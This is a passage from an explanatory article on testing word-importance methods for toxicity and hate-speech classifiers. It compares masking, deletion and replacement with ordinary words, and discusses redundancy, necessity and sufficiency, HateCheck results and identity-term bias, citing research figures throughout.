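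They then compared the two methods with the remove-and-retrain test on film reviews. Deleting 10% of the words lowered accuracy to 74.6% when the words were chosen by deletion, 76.2% when they were chosen by marginalization and 89.2% when they were chosen at random. The difference between the first two was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the other five comparisons in this series found no significant difference. Both methods find important words, and there is little evidence that either is better.

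One reason may be that deleting a single token lowered these classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which left little for realistic replacements to correct. LIME, which deletes about half of the words in each altered copy, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's words, its explanations improved in the retraining tests. Deleting the top 30% of words reduced accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for the original LIME. Realistic replacements may therefore be more useful in tests that remove many words at once.

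The mask test does not favour Ebert and colleagues' gradient-based salience list in this way, but the ranking of their three lists could still depend on the mask token. A developer can check this by repeating the comparison, once deleting the words and once replacing them with ordinary ones. If the salience list still produces the largest drop each time, the removal method is unlikely to explain its lead.

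### Neutral words, milder words and rewrites

Different replacements test different things. The table continues the invented example, in which the original comment has a probability of 0.95.

| Replacement for "idiot" | Probability | Drop | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "guys" (neutral word) | 0.10 | 0.85 | The effect of an insult compared with no insult |
| "fool" (milder insult) | 0.80 | 0.15 | The effect of this insult compared with a weaker one |
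| Average over likely words | 0.77 | 0.18 | What the word adds to what the context suggests |
| "you don't have the brains for it" (rewrite) | 0.25 | 0.70 | The effect of the wording when the meaning stays similar |

The first two rows suggest that the classifier reacts to insults in general and not just to "idiot". The last row points to a weakness, because the rewritten comment is still insulting but gets a low score. A mask token cannot separate these cases because it removes the word along with its meaning, and a reader could fill the blank with either an insult or a harmless word.

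A neutral word also has to fit the sentence. "Table" is harmless, but "you table" is so odd that the input becomes unfamiliar again. One solution, described in the next section, is to take the replacements from neutral comments.

The choice of replacement word matters even more for identity terms. In "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people", replacing "gay" with "straight" tests whether the classifier treats two sexual orientations differently, while replacing it with "young" tests whether the classifier reacts to any mention of sexual orientation. If "gay" and "straight" raise the score equally, only the second test would reveal a problem.

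Counterfactual editors automate the search for replacements. They look for a small change to a text that changes the classifier's decision. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, use such an editor to make toxic comments harmless while preserving the rest of their meaning:

1. A salience method ranks the words by their importance to a toxicity classifier.
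2. The editor masks important words one after another, and a language model proposes replacements.
3. The editor searches for a version with a high probability of "non-toxic" and a meaning close to the original. It minimises −p(non-toxic) + 0.3·d, where d is the distance in meaning, from 0 to 1.
4. If the result contains at least two changes, a second salience method estimates which of them mattered, and the editor repeats the search with this information.

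In one of their examples, the first search replaces a swear word with "hell" and also changes "you" to "they". The second change is unnecessary, and the last step is meant to undo such changes.

The resulting drop is not comparable with an average over likely words, because the editor searches for replacements that lower this particular classifier's score. A large drop is therefore partly a product of the search. In the invented example, the editor might choose "guys" because it gives the lowest score, even though the language model assigns "moron" twice the probability. If the editor succeeds, some plausible change alters the decision, but a typical change might not.

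The edited text may also still be toxic. Bhan and colleagues point out that their method resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to a text so that a classifier mislabels it, so they scored the edited texts with a second toxicity classifier. On DynaHate, a collection of hateful comments written to evade detection, this second classifier rated 83% of the edited texts non-toxic. An older method, CondBERT, reached 92%, but its texts were less similar in meaning to the originals (69 compared with 86 on a scale of 100).

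In *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) choose replacements without a toxicity classifier. They fine-tune one language model on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. Their program masks the words where the two models' predictions differ most, then favours replacements that are likely under the first model but not the second. The classifier under test doesn't influence the choice, so a drop with these replacements would be easier to interpret than one from Bhan and colleagues' editor.

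One of their examples also shows a limit of testing identity terms. The program changes "There's so many black people around", a complaint about a neighbourhood, to "There's so many people around". Removing "black" takes away the racist meaning, so a good classifier should give the new version a lower score. A test that counted every drop in score after removing "black" as bias would penalise the classifier for a correct response.

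Rewriting a comment to keep its hostile meaning without its toxic words is harder, and sometimes no acceptable rewrite may exist. For *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), the language model Qwen-Max rewrote toxic sentences in more civil language while preserving their emotional tone, and annotators checked the results. They accepted 482 rewrites unchanged, edited 1,085, marked 709 samples as non-toxic, and discarded 2,856 as too toxic. A test built from such rewrites would leave out more than half of the samples, including the worst abuse.

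Researchers also use rewriting to test current language models that label comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has two of Anthropic's Claude models rate the original and rewritten versions of selected news-site comments. Each rating is a letter on a scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", so researchers can count how many labels change even without a probability.

### Edited text and large language models

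The classifier partly determines whether ordinary words are worth the effort. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* compares two Gemma-2b classifiers of film reviews. One was fine-tuned on the reviews, and the other is a general instruction-following model that receives the task in a prompt.

In these tests, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh removed 10% to 50% of the tokens, starting with the most important. They also trained three language models as editors to fill the gaps with words that fit the opposite label. An altered text counted as out of distribution if the classifier's underlying language model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range across three salience methods, and the range in the last row also covers all three editors.

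| Replacement | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, general model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Words from an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Using ordinary words instead of a mask makes a very large difference for the general model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the fine-tuned model's low figures as a sign that it tolerates altered text, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to recognise normal language. The fine-tuned model may have become worse at detecting strange text, so its low figures do not prove that its predictions for masked comments are reliable.

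The editors also provide a test of Grad-L2. With the fine-tuned model, an editor had to change an average of 33% to 36% of the tokens to reverse a film-review prediction when Grad-L2 chose them, compared with 44% to 46% when they were chosen at random. These averages count texts whose label never changed as 50%. With the general model, the gap was smaller, at 41% to 42% for Grad-L2 and 44% to 45% for random tokens. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the general model. A salience list made from a general model's gradients could therefore be much less useful than one from a fine-tuned classifier.

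A language model can also edit its own input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, change it slightly so that their own answer would change, and then classify the new version. The models ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. A small model's edit may therefore fail because the model edits badly rather than because the changed words are unimportant.

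Asking the models to name the key words before editing made their edits more similar to human highlights but less successful at changing the prediction. In a toxicity test, an instruction to replace "the offensive words" could have the same effect, because it would direct the edits to words that people find offensive even if the classifier relies on others.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that any removal test is reliable for large language models. They note that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after all the emotional words are gone, may refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural, and may react to a missing comma. Edited texts could also contain hidden patterns that the model uses. The first observation is a valid result of the test, because it shows that the prediction does not need those words. The other problems call for a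 control in which the same editor replaces neutral words in the same comments. A developer can run each version several times and compare the resulting changes in predictions with those from replacing insults.

Recent studies have not settled on a standard replacement. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses end-of-text tokens, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses blank spaces. The rankings reversed in Pham and colleagues' tests, so scores from these studies are not directly comparable.

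## Comments with several toxic words, and the reverse test of adding words

Ebert and colleagues mask one term at a time, so a second insult in a comment can hide the effect of the first.

### When one insult is enough

Suppose that each insult triggers the label with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and that a comment without insults has a probability of 0.05. A comment avoids the label only if nothing triggers it, so the probability with k insults is

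p = 1 − 0.95 · 0.1^k

| Insults in the comment | Probability of "toxic" | Drop from masking one | Drop from masking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.086 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.949 |

All the insults in this example are equally strong, but masking the only insult in a comment lowers the probability by 0.855, while masking one of two lowers it by 0.086. A developer who masked "stupid" and "idiot" separately in "you stupid idiot" might therefore conclude that the classifier depended on something else. Masking both words together lowers the probability by 0.94, which shows that it depends on them. Using log-odds narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since they fall by 5.2 when the only insult is masked and by 2.4 when one of two is masked.

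The mean drop of 0.34 for the salience list could therefore come from words with a much stronger effect. In this example, the mean drop would be 0.34 if a third of the comments contained one insult and the rest contained two.

Redundancy can also hide bias. If a comment contains both "gay" and "idiot", masking "gay" may hardly change the score, even if the classifier would label a harmless comment toxic because it contains "gay".

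To detect redundancy, a developer can mask all the listed words in a comment at once and compare the resulting drop with the drops from masking each word alone. A developer can also test each pair of words wherever it occurs, since a list of ten words has only 45 pairs.

### When two words matter only together

The opposite can happen too. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) point out that "They are terrible" is toxic after "These people are immigrants" but not after "I don't like these computers". Suppose a classifier gives a comment a toxicity probability of 0.90 if it contains both "immigrants" and "terrible", and 0.05 otherwise. Masking either word, or both, then lowers the probability by 0.85.

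| | Two insults | "immigrants" and "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from masking either word | 0.086 | 0.85 |
| Drop from masking both | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| Joint drop minus the two single drops | 0.77 | −0.85 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The third row distinguishes the two cases because it is positive when one word can substitute for the other and negative when both are needed. The Shapley value, which averages a word's effect with and without the other word, is nearly the same in both columns. A single importance score per word can therefore hide the difference, even if the method tests every combination of words.

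The large drop for "immigrants" is not a sign of bias, because whether "They are terrible" is toxic depends on whom it is about.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automatically search for the words in a prompt that, alone or in combination, lead a language model to write toxic text. Their program generates 100 outputs per prompt and uses a toxicity classifier to calculate the share that is toxic. It then masks each word in turn with underscores and measures the share again. A word counts as an explanation if masking it brings the share below a threshold. The program next tries sets of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skips any set that contains a smaller explanation. Applied to the comments above with a threshold of 0.5, this search would return the two insults as a pair, but "immigrants" and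 "terrible" as two separate explanations.

In the toxicity tests, the explanations averaged 1.08 words for one language model and 1.15 for another. The program tries single words first and stops after five explanations, so these averages don't show that combinations are rare. Some of the single words may also have been included by chance. A prompt that leads to toxic text 3% of the time has a 5% chance of producing none in 100 outputs, even with nothing masked.

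### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word two scores instead of one. Let a be the word and c a text drawn at random from texts similar to the original comment. For a toxicity classifier, the definitions are:

necessity = P(replacing a changes the label to "non-toxic" | c contains a and has the label "toxic")

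sufficiency = P(inserting a changes the label to "toxic" | c lacks a and has the label "non-toxic")

The classifier assigned the labels here. In the comment with two insults, each insult has low necessity and high sufficiency. "Immigrants" and "terrible" have high necessity and low sufficiency.

Balkır and colleagues give the example "I hate women". For a good hate-speech classifier, the word "women" in this sentence should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

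DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER metric, also called sufficiency, instead measures how much the probability drops when the classifier gets only the chosen words. Suppose the classifier gives a hateful comment about Muslims a probability of 0.95 and the word "Muslims" alone 0.90. The word's ERASER sufficiency is 0.05, which is a good score because lower is better. In Balkır and colleagues' sense, a high value means that the word is enough, and the sufficiency would be 0.81 if inserting "Muslims" changed the label of 81 out of 100 non-hateful texts. Their version also puts the word into a sentence, whereas ERASER gives the classifier the word alone, which is an unusual comment.

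A masking test roughly measures whether a term is necessary for a model's prediction, using probabilities instead of labels. Ebert and colleagues, however, call a model sensitive to a term if the term's presence is sufficient to make a certain label likely, whatever the context. They expect masking the term to lower such a model's probability for that label, but the example with two insults shows that it may not.

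### Filling the gaps with neutral text

Estimating both probabilities directly would take too many runs of the classifier, so Balkır and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. They mask random subsets of the words in a comment. The subsets for a word's necessity always include that word, and the subsets for its sufficiency never do.
2. A version of the language model GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven tokens.
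3. The classifier labels the new texts.
4. For necessity, they average how often the label changes. For sufficiency, they average how often it stays "hateful" and subtract a baseline.

Texts with fewer replaced words count more towards necessity. A text with k replaced words gets a weight proportional to 1/k, which divides the credit for a changed label among those words. The weighting for sufficiency divides the credit among the words that remain, so texts with more replaced words count more.

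The random subsets reduce the problem of redundancy. If a comment consists of two insults and either one is enough for the label, replacing only the first doesn't change the label, but replacing both does. With weights of 1 and 1/2 for these two replacements, the first insult gets a necessity of 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, whereas masking it alone would have given 0.

Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 130,430 comments from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news sites. They used only comments labelled neutral because a model trained on all kinds of comments might complete a sentence about Muslims with an insult. The classifier would then rightly call the text hateful, but the test would attribute that label to the word "Muslims". In early trials, they also tried input marginalization with BERT, but BERT kept producing the same few common words.

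The neutral model turned "I hate [group]" into sentences such as "I hate surprises" and "This is a subreddit I hate". Some results were not clean tests. For "[group] are the dumbest people", one version was "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which adds a negation and names another group. The quality of the results also tended to fall as the number of gaps rose.

### Results on HateCheck

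Balkır and colleagues used test sentences from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short English texts built to find specific weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 kinds of test. They made most of the texts from templates such as "I hate [group]", which they filled with seven groups. Each harmless text is a close variation of a hateful one, so a classifier cannot do well by recognising keywords.

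The researchers tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on three kinds of test.

| System | Neutral, e.g. "I live with two [group]" | Positive, e.g. "I love [group]" | Hateful, e.g. "I hate [group]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT classifier | 20.6 | 21.7 | 88.6 |
| Second BERT classifier | 58.7 | 52.9 | 90.7 |
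| Perspective | 84.1 | 54.0 | 98.6 |
| SiftNinja | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.9 |

SiftNinja's perfect scores on harmless statements mean little, because it missed nearly all of the hateful ones. Perspective recognised hate well but labelled almost half of the positive statements hateful. These figures describe the systems as they were in 2020.

HateCheck records wrong labels but not which word caused them. Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general, on each of two sets of Twitter posts and one set of Reddit posts. They took 120 explicitly hateful HateCheck texts about women or Muslims and calculated the necessity and sufficiency of the group's name in those that each classifier had labelled correctly. They then measured false alarms, the share of neutral and positive statements about the same group that the classifier labelled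 hateful or abusive.

| Training data and label | Group | Necessity | Necessity with mask tokens | Sufficiency | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 1, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Twitter 1, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Twitter 1, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Twitter 1, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Twitter 2, hate | women | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 2% |
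| Twitter 2, hate | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Twitter 2, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Twitter 2, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Reddit, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 42% |
| Reddit, abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 96% |

In the first two rows, "women" and "Muslims" have similar necessity (0.82 and 0.89), so a test that only removes words would barely distinguish them. But the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless statements about women and 78% of those about Muslims. Sufficiency reflects this difference, at 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims".

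Across the table, sufficiency correlates more strongly with false alarms (0.95) than necessity does (0.49, or 0.55 with mask tokens). The sample is small, with twelve rows from six classifiers and two groups, and each classifier comes from a single training run. Even so, the results suggest that a developer worried about false alarms should test the effect of adding a word as well as removing one.

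Low necessity is a sign of a different error, labelling complaints about objects as abuse. The first Twitter abuse classifier has the lowest necessity for both groups, which suggests that its predictions depend little on the target of the abuse. It also labelled as abusive 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Reddit hate classifier has the highest necessity for both groups and labelled none of these complaints as hate.

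Methods that give one score per word missed some of these differences. For "Muslims", the average SHAP score (an estimate of the Shapley value) was 0.39 in the first Twitter abuse classifier and 0.37 in the second, although the classifiers' false-alarm rates were 78% and 22%.

For the column with mask tokens, Balkır and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same words masked but left the gaps unfilled. Necessity fell in all twelve rows, from an average of 0.80 to 0.60. This is likely because "I hate" followed by a mask could still be about a group of people, whereas "I hate surprises" could not. If so, masking underestimates how much a classifier depends on the group's name. The order of the classifiers stayed similar, and they consider masks good enough for a quick first check.

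The sufficiency scores changed by at most 0.01 in the repeat, which is odd because the same change of method lowered necessity by as much as 0.35. Anyone who reruns the experiment with the published code should check this result.

### Adding words to harmless comments

Ebert and colleagues also ran their masking test in reverse. They took 10,000 random non-toxic test comments, inserted each seed term at a random position in each comment and measured the change in the probability of "toxic":

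change(S) = 1/(m·|S|) · Σ Σ [p(x with s inserted) − p(x)], summed over the terms s in S and the m comments x

| Seed list | Mean rise in probability | Standard deviation between terms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| PMI | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Aggregated salient terms | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The lists rank in the same order as in the masking test, and this comparison is fairer. Every term goes into the same 10,000 comments, so differences in starting probability or comment length cannot explain the gaps between the lists. Rare terms get as many trials as common ones. The comments contain no mask tokens and should rarely contain another insult that makes the new one redundant.

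The formula gives every term the same weight, so the gap between the salience and PMI lists must come from the words they do not share. The five words only on the salience list raise the probability by 0.20 more, on average, than the five only on the PMI list, which fits the masking results.

For the salience list, the rise of 0.41 from adding words is larger than the drop of 0.34 from masking them, and the PMI list shows the same pattern. This may be because toxic comments often contain a second insult that keeps the score high when the first is masked. For identity terms, the drop of 0.12 from masking is larger than the rise of 0.06 from adding them. This may be because these words matter mostly in combination with hostile language, as "immigrants" does with "terrible". But the differences are small compared with the variation between identity terms, and the classifier's reaction to mask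 tokens could also explain them.

The main weakness of the test is that it inserts the word at a random position. It can turn "Thanks for fixing the dates" into "Thanks for gay fixing the dates", which hardly anyone would write. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be ungrammatical but are not concerned, because many comments in the data are ungrammatical too. This only partly answers the problem, because people's mistakes follow patterns that the classifier has seen in training, and a misplaced adjective may not. An oddly placed word could raise the score because it is strange, or fail to raise it because it is not part of a phrase such as "I am gay". Inserting neutral words like "table" in the same positions would show how much of the change in score comes from disrupting the sentence.

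Some of the inserted words may never have reached the classifier, which reads at most 128 tokens. If the program chose the position before cutting off long comments, a word inserted past the limit had no effect. This would lower the averages for all three lists.

The meaning of a rise in the score also depends on the added word. Adding "idiot" to a friendly comment can make it insulting, so a higher score may be correct. A large rise after adding "muslim" is almost always an error, because the word should not make a harmless comment toxic. The test is therefore most informative for identity terms.

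### Whether the classifier is sensitive to identity terms

Ebert and colleagues conclude from the average rise of 0.06 that their model "does not seem sensitive" to the list of identity terms. That is fair on average, but an average can hide a strong word, as in the masking test. The standard deviation of 0.08 would allow one term to raise the probability by about 0.33, more than the average word on the PMI list, while the other twelve raised it by about 0.04 each.

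Large differences between the terms are plausible given the training data. Dixon and colleagues list how often each of the 13 terms occurs in toxic comments and in all comments.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
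| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Only three of the terms are at least four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. A classifier has little reason to associate "atheist" or "feminist" with toxicity, and including such words lowers the list's mean. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments with "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' data are toxic, compared with 34.4% of those with "homosexual", 13.1% of those with "black" and 9.6% of all comments.

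The BERT classifier's score of 0.85 for the harmless sentence about being "disrespectful to gay and all other people" is a clear error. The word "gay" may not have caused it, because "disrespectful" could also have raised the score.

An older classifier trained on Wikipedia comments provides a cleaner comparison. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) report that their convolutional network, a simpler type of model than BERT, gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. They also used integrated gradients to measure each term's average contribution to the toxicity score across the test comments. It was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer" and 0.012 for "lesbian". "Gay" therefore contributed more than 20 times as much as "lesbian", although both words name a sexual orientation.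 BERT may behave differently, but the same imbalance in the data could affect it too.

Two experiments show that training can change this behaviour. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages with identity terms to the training data. They measured bias by adding up how far each term's false-positive rate was from the overall rate, and this sum fell from 74 to 53. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it. Liu and Avci instead penalised their network during training for attributing toxicity to identity terms. "I am gay" then scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144, and the network was no less accurate on the Wikipedia comments. They warn that such a network may also ignore an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

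Even if a classifier reacts less to identity terms alone, it may still overreact when they are combined with other words. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose training had already reduced false alarms for sentences that mention identity groups, using adjectives that ranged from very negative to very positive. After "They are", only negative adjectives raised the general toxicity score. When a specific group replaced "They", neutral and sometimes even positive adjectives raised the scores for some types of toxicity. A test that inserts "muslim" at random positions could miss this, because the effect depends on the combination of the group and the adjective.

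A developer can test for such combinations by putting each of the 13 terms into the same complete sentences, some neutral and some positive, and reporting each term's scores separately. The sentences stay grammatical, and averaging with "atheist" and "feminist" cannot hide a large change in score caused by "gay".

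## What a drop in probability shows about how the model uses a word

If masking the words on the salience list lowers the probability of "toxic" far more than masking control words does, and ordinary replacements give the same result, the classifier's predictions depend on those words. Developers often also conclude that the classifier processes comments superficially, that the salience method works, or that some part of the network detects the words. The drop in probability is weaker evidence for each of these claims than it seems.

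### When a perfect classifier would react too

There is good reason to suspect that the classifier in the masking experiment processes comments superficially. Wikipedia comments in Crothers and colleagues' sample averaged 97 tokens, so a mean drop in probability of 0.34 from masking a single word is large. The classifier also labelled "kobe is the best fuckin player ever" toxic, although annotators had labelled it non-toxic.

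An insult is often what makes a comment toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues quote the post "What if his opinion is that most other commenters are idiots?", in which annotators marked only "idiots" as toxic. Replacing "idiots" with "teachers" makes the question harmless, so even a perfect classifier would lower the probability that it is toxic from 1 to 0.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant words from necessary ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant because replacing it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is often necessary, and even a perfect reader depends on it. Depending on a necessary word is a fault only if the model doesn't also use the other words that matter.

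A correlation between a word and a label isn't always misleading. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts "pizza" with "amazing" in reviews. Some group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as criticism. Similarly, in toxicity data, a correlation with the toxic label is less likely to be misleading for "asshole" than for "gay".

A changed prediction is therefore a fault only if the true label stays the same. The table shows the four possible cases for toxic comments that a classifier labels correctly at first. The classifier's labels after masking are made-up examples.

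| Change to the comment | True label afterwards | Classifier's label afterwards | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teachers" replaces "idiots" in the question above | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | None |
| "editor" replaces "idiot" in "Dick, you are an idiot" | Non-toxic | Toxic | The classifier reacts to something harmless, perhaps the name |
| "Loser" disappears from a post that also says "your weak blood is supported by welfare" | Toxic | Non-toxic | The classifier misses the remaining abuse |
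| The same change to the same post | Toxic | Toxic | None visible |

In the last case, the classifier could still be right for a bad reason, such as reacting to the word "blood". Most of the examples replace words with ordinary ones because a comment with a gap has no clear true label.

Crothers and colleagues say that masking a word is like an adversarial attack if the text's true label stays the same. One of their examples is a news report about a recall vote in Venezuela. Masking "vote" changes a classifier's label from world news to business news, and so does replacing "vote" with "election". The topic hasn't changed, so the classifier is too sensitive to this word.

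If the probability doesn't drop, that can also reveal a fault in the model. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then removed the questions. The model still gave the same answer in 64% of cases, usually with almost the same confidence, although a person could not answer without knowing the question.

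*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that correspond to these faults. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that should flip the true label and checks that the prediction flips too. Masking identity terms is mostly an invariance test. Masking insults mixes the two, because some comments become harmless and others stay toxic.

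### Separating justified drops from excessive ones

If s is the share of comments that become harmless without the word, then

mean drop = s · (mean drop in comments that become harmless) + (1 − s) · (mean drop in comments that stay toxic)

For a perfect classifier, the two drops on the right are 1 and 0, so its mean drop is simply s. If 34% of the comments became harmless, a perfect classifier would produce exactly the 0.34 that Ebert and colleagues found for the salience list. Much worse classifiers could produce the same figure:

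| Classifier | Drop in comments that become harmless | Drop in comments that stay toxic | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Reacts to the word regardless of the rest | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reacts only where it should not | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

A developer could test for this by replacing the word with a neutral one in a few hundred comments and asking annotators whether each edited comment is still toxic. If the model's predicted probability of toxicity dropped sharply for the comments that are still toxic, that would show the model depends too much on the word.

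The true value of s is hard to guess. Pavlopoulos and colleagues examined 1,354 toxic comments that people had rewritten to be civil and in which a model had marked toxic passages. The writers had changed every marked passage in all but six comments. This suggests that the passages had to be changed, but it doesn't show that changing them was enough, because the writers could change the rest of the comment too. In another dataset, an automatic rewriting system changed at least part of every marked passage in 62% of the posts. A toxicity classifier still labelled about 12% of those rewritten posts toxic, so either the new words or the rest of the post was toxic.

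Another way to detect excessive dependence is to keep the word and change the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a word only tests whether it is necessary, whereas a model that depends too much on a word treats it as sufficient. They define necessity and sufficiency by the true label, while Balkır and colleagues used the classifier's label. Comparing the two can reveal excessive dependence. For example, the word "Muslims" is almost never sufficient to make a harmless text hateful, yet its sufficiency for one classifier's "hate" label was 0.81.

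For "idiot", a developer could compare "you are an idiot" with "I felt like an idiot". But a classifier might get the second sentence wrong because it handles self-criticism badly, not because it labels every comment with "idiot" toxic. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that it does if the two sentences share most of their words. On pairs that share most of their words but where one sentence doesn't follow from the other, RoBERTa was right in 94% of cases from its usual dataset but only 56% from a test set with harder grammar. A developer should therefore try several harmless uses of the word before concluding that the word causes the errors.

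### Whether the drop confirms the salience method

Ebert and colleagues treat the large drop for the salience list as support for their method of finding important words. The argument has some force because masking, unlike Grad-L2, shows whether losing a whole word raises or lowers the probability. The researchers also chose the words from training comments and masked them in test comments, so a large drop was not guaranteed.

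Even so, the two measurements are closely related. Let g be the gradient of the log-odds at a word, x the word's embedding and m the embedding of the mask token. For small changes,

drop in log-odds ≈ g · (x − m) = ‖g‖ · ‖x − m‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and x − m. The Grad-L2 score is ‖g‖, so it is one of the factors in the drop. Suppose that ‖g‖ is 2 and ‖x − m‖ is 1.5. The formula predicts a drop of 1.5 if cos θ is 0.5, no change if it is 0, and a rise of 1.5 if it is −0.5.

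Part of the agreement between gradients and masking is therefore built in. However, a long gradient does not guarantee a large drop, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, which would give a change of only 0.1 in this example. The formula is also unreliable for changes as large as replacing a word, unless the classifier is close to linear over that distance.

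Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, in *Behind the [MASK]*, also treat a drop in probability after masking as a sign that the highlights are faithful. As a second check, they restore the tokens to the masked text and measure the rise. If the rest of the text stays the same, both checks compare the same two texts, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Ju and colleagues object more generally that deleting a word and recording the change is itself a salience method, the leave-one-out score, so a removal test compares one salience method with another rather than with the truth. They could make any of three methods come out best by changing how the test removed words, much as Pham and colleagues reversed their rankings. They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods quantitatively.

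This conclusion is too strong for a developer who only wants to know what happens when a word is missing, because removing the word measures that directly, apart from any side effects of the removal. The objection is much stronger if the developer wants to know whether Grad-L2 describes how the classifier reaches its predictions. Planted shortcuts give better evidence on that question, because the researchers know the rule in advance.

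### What faithfulness requires

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They found that researchers had no agreed definition of such a process and relied on three assumptions instead:

- **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
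- **Prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Tests that erase words rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that each part of the input contributes to the prediction independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption but do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption fails when a comment contains two insults and either one is enough for the label.

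They also argue that people's judgements of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, even if the explanation is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It would help users make better decisions, because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning.

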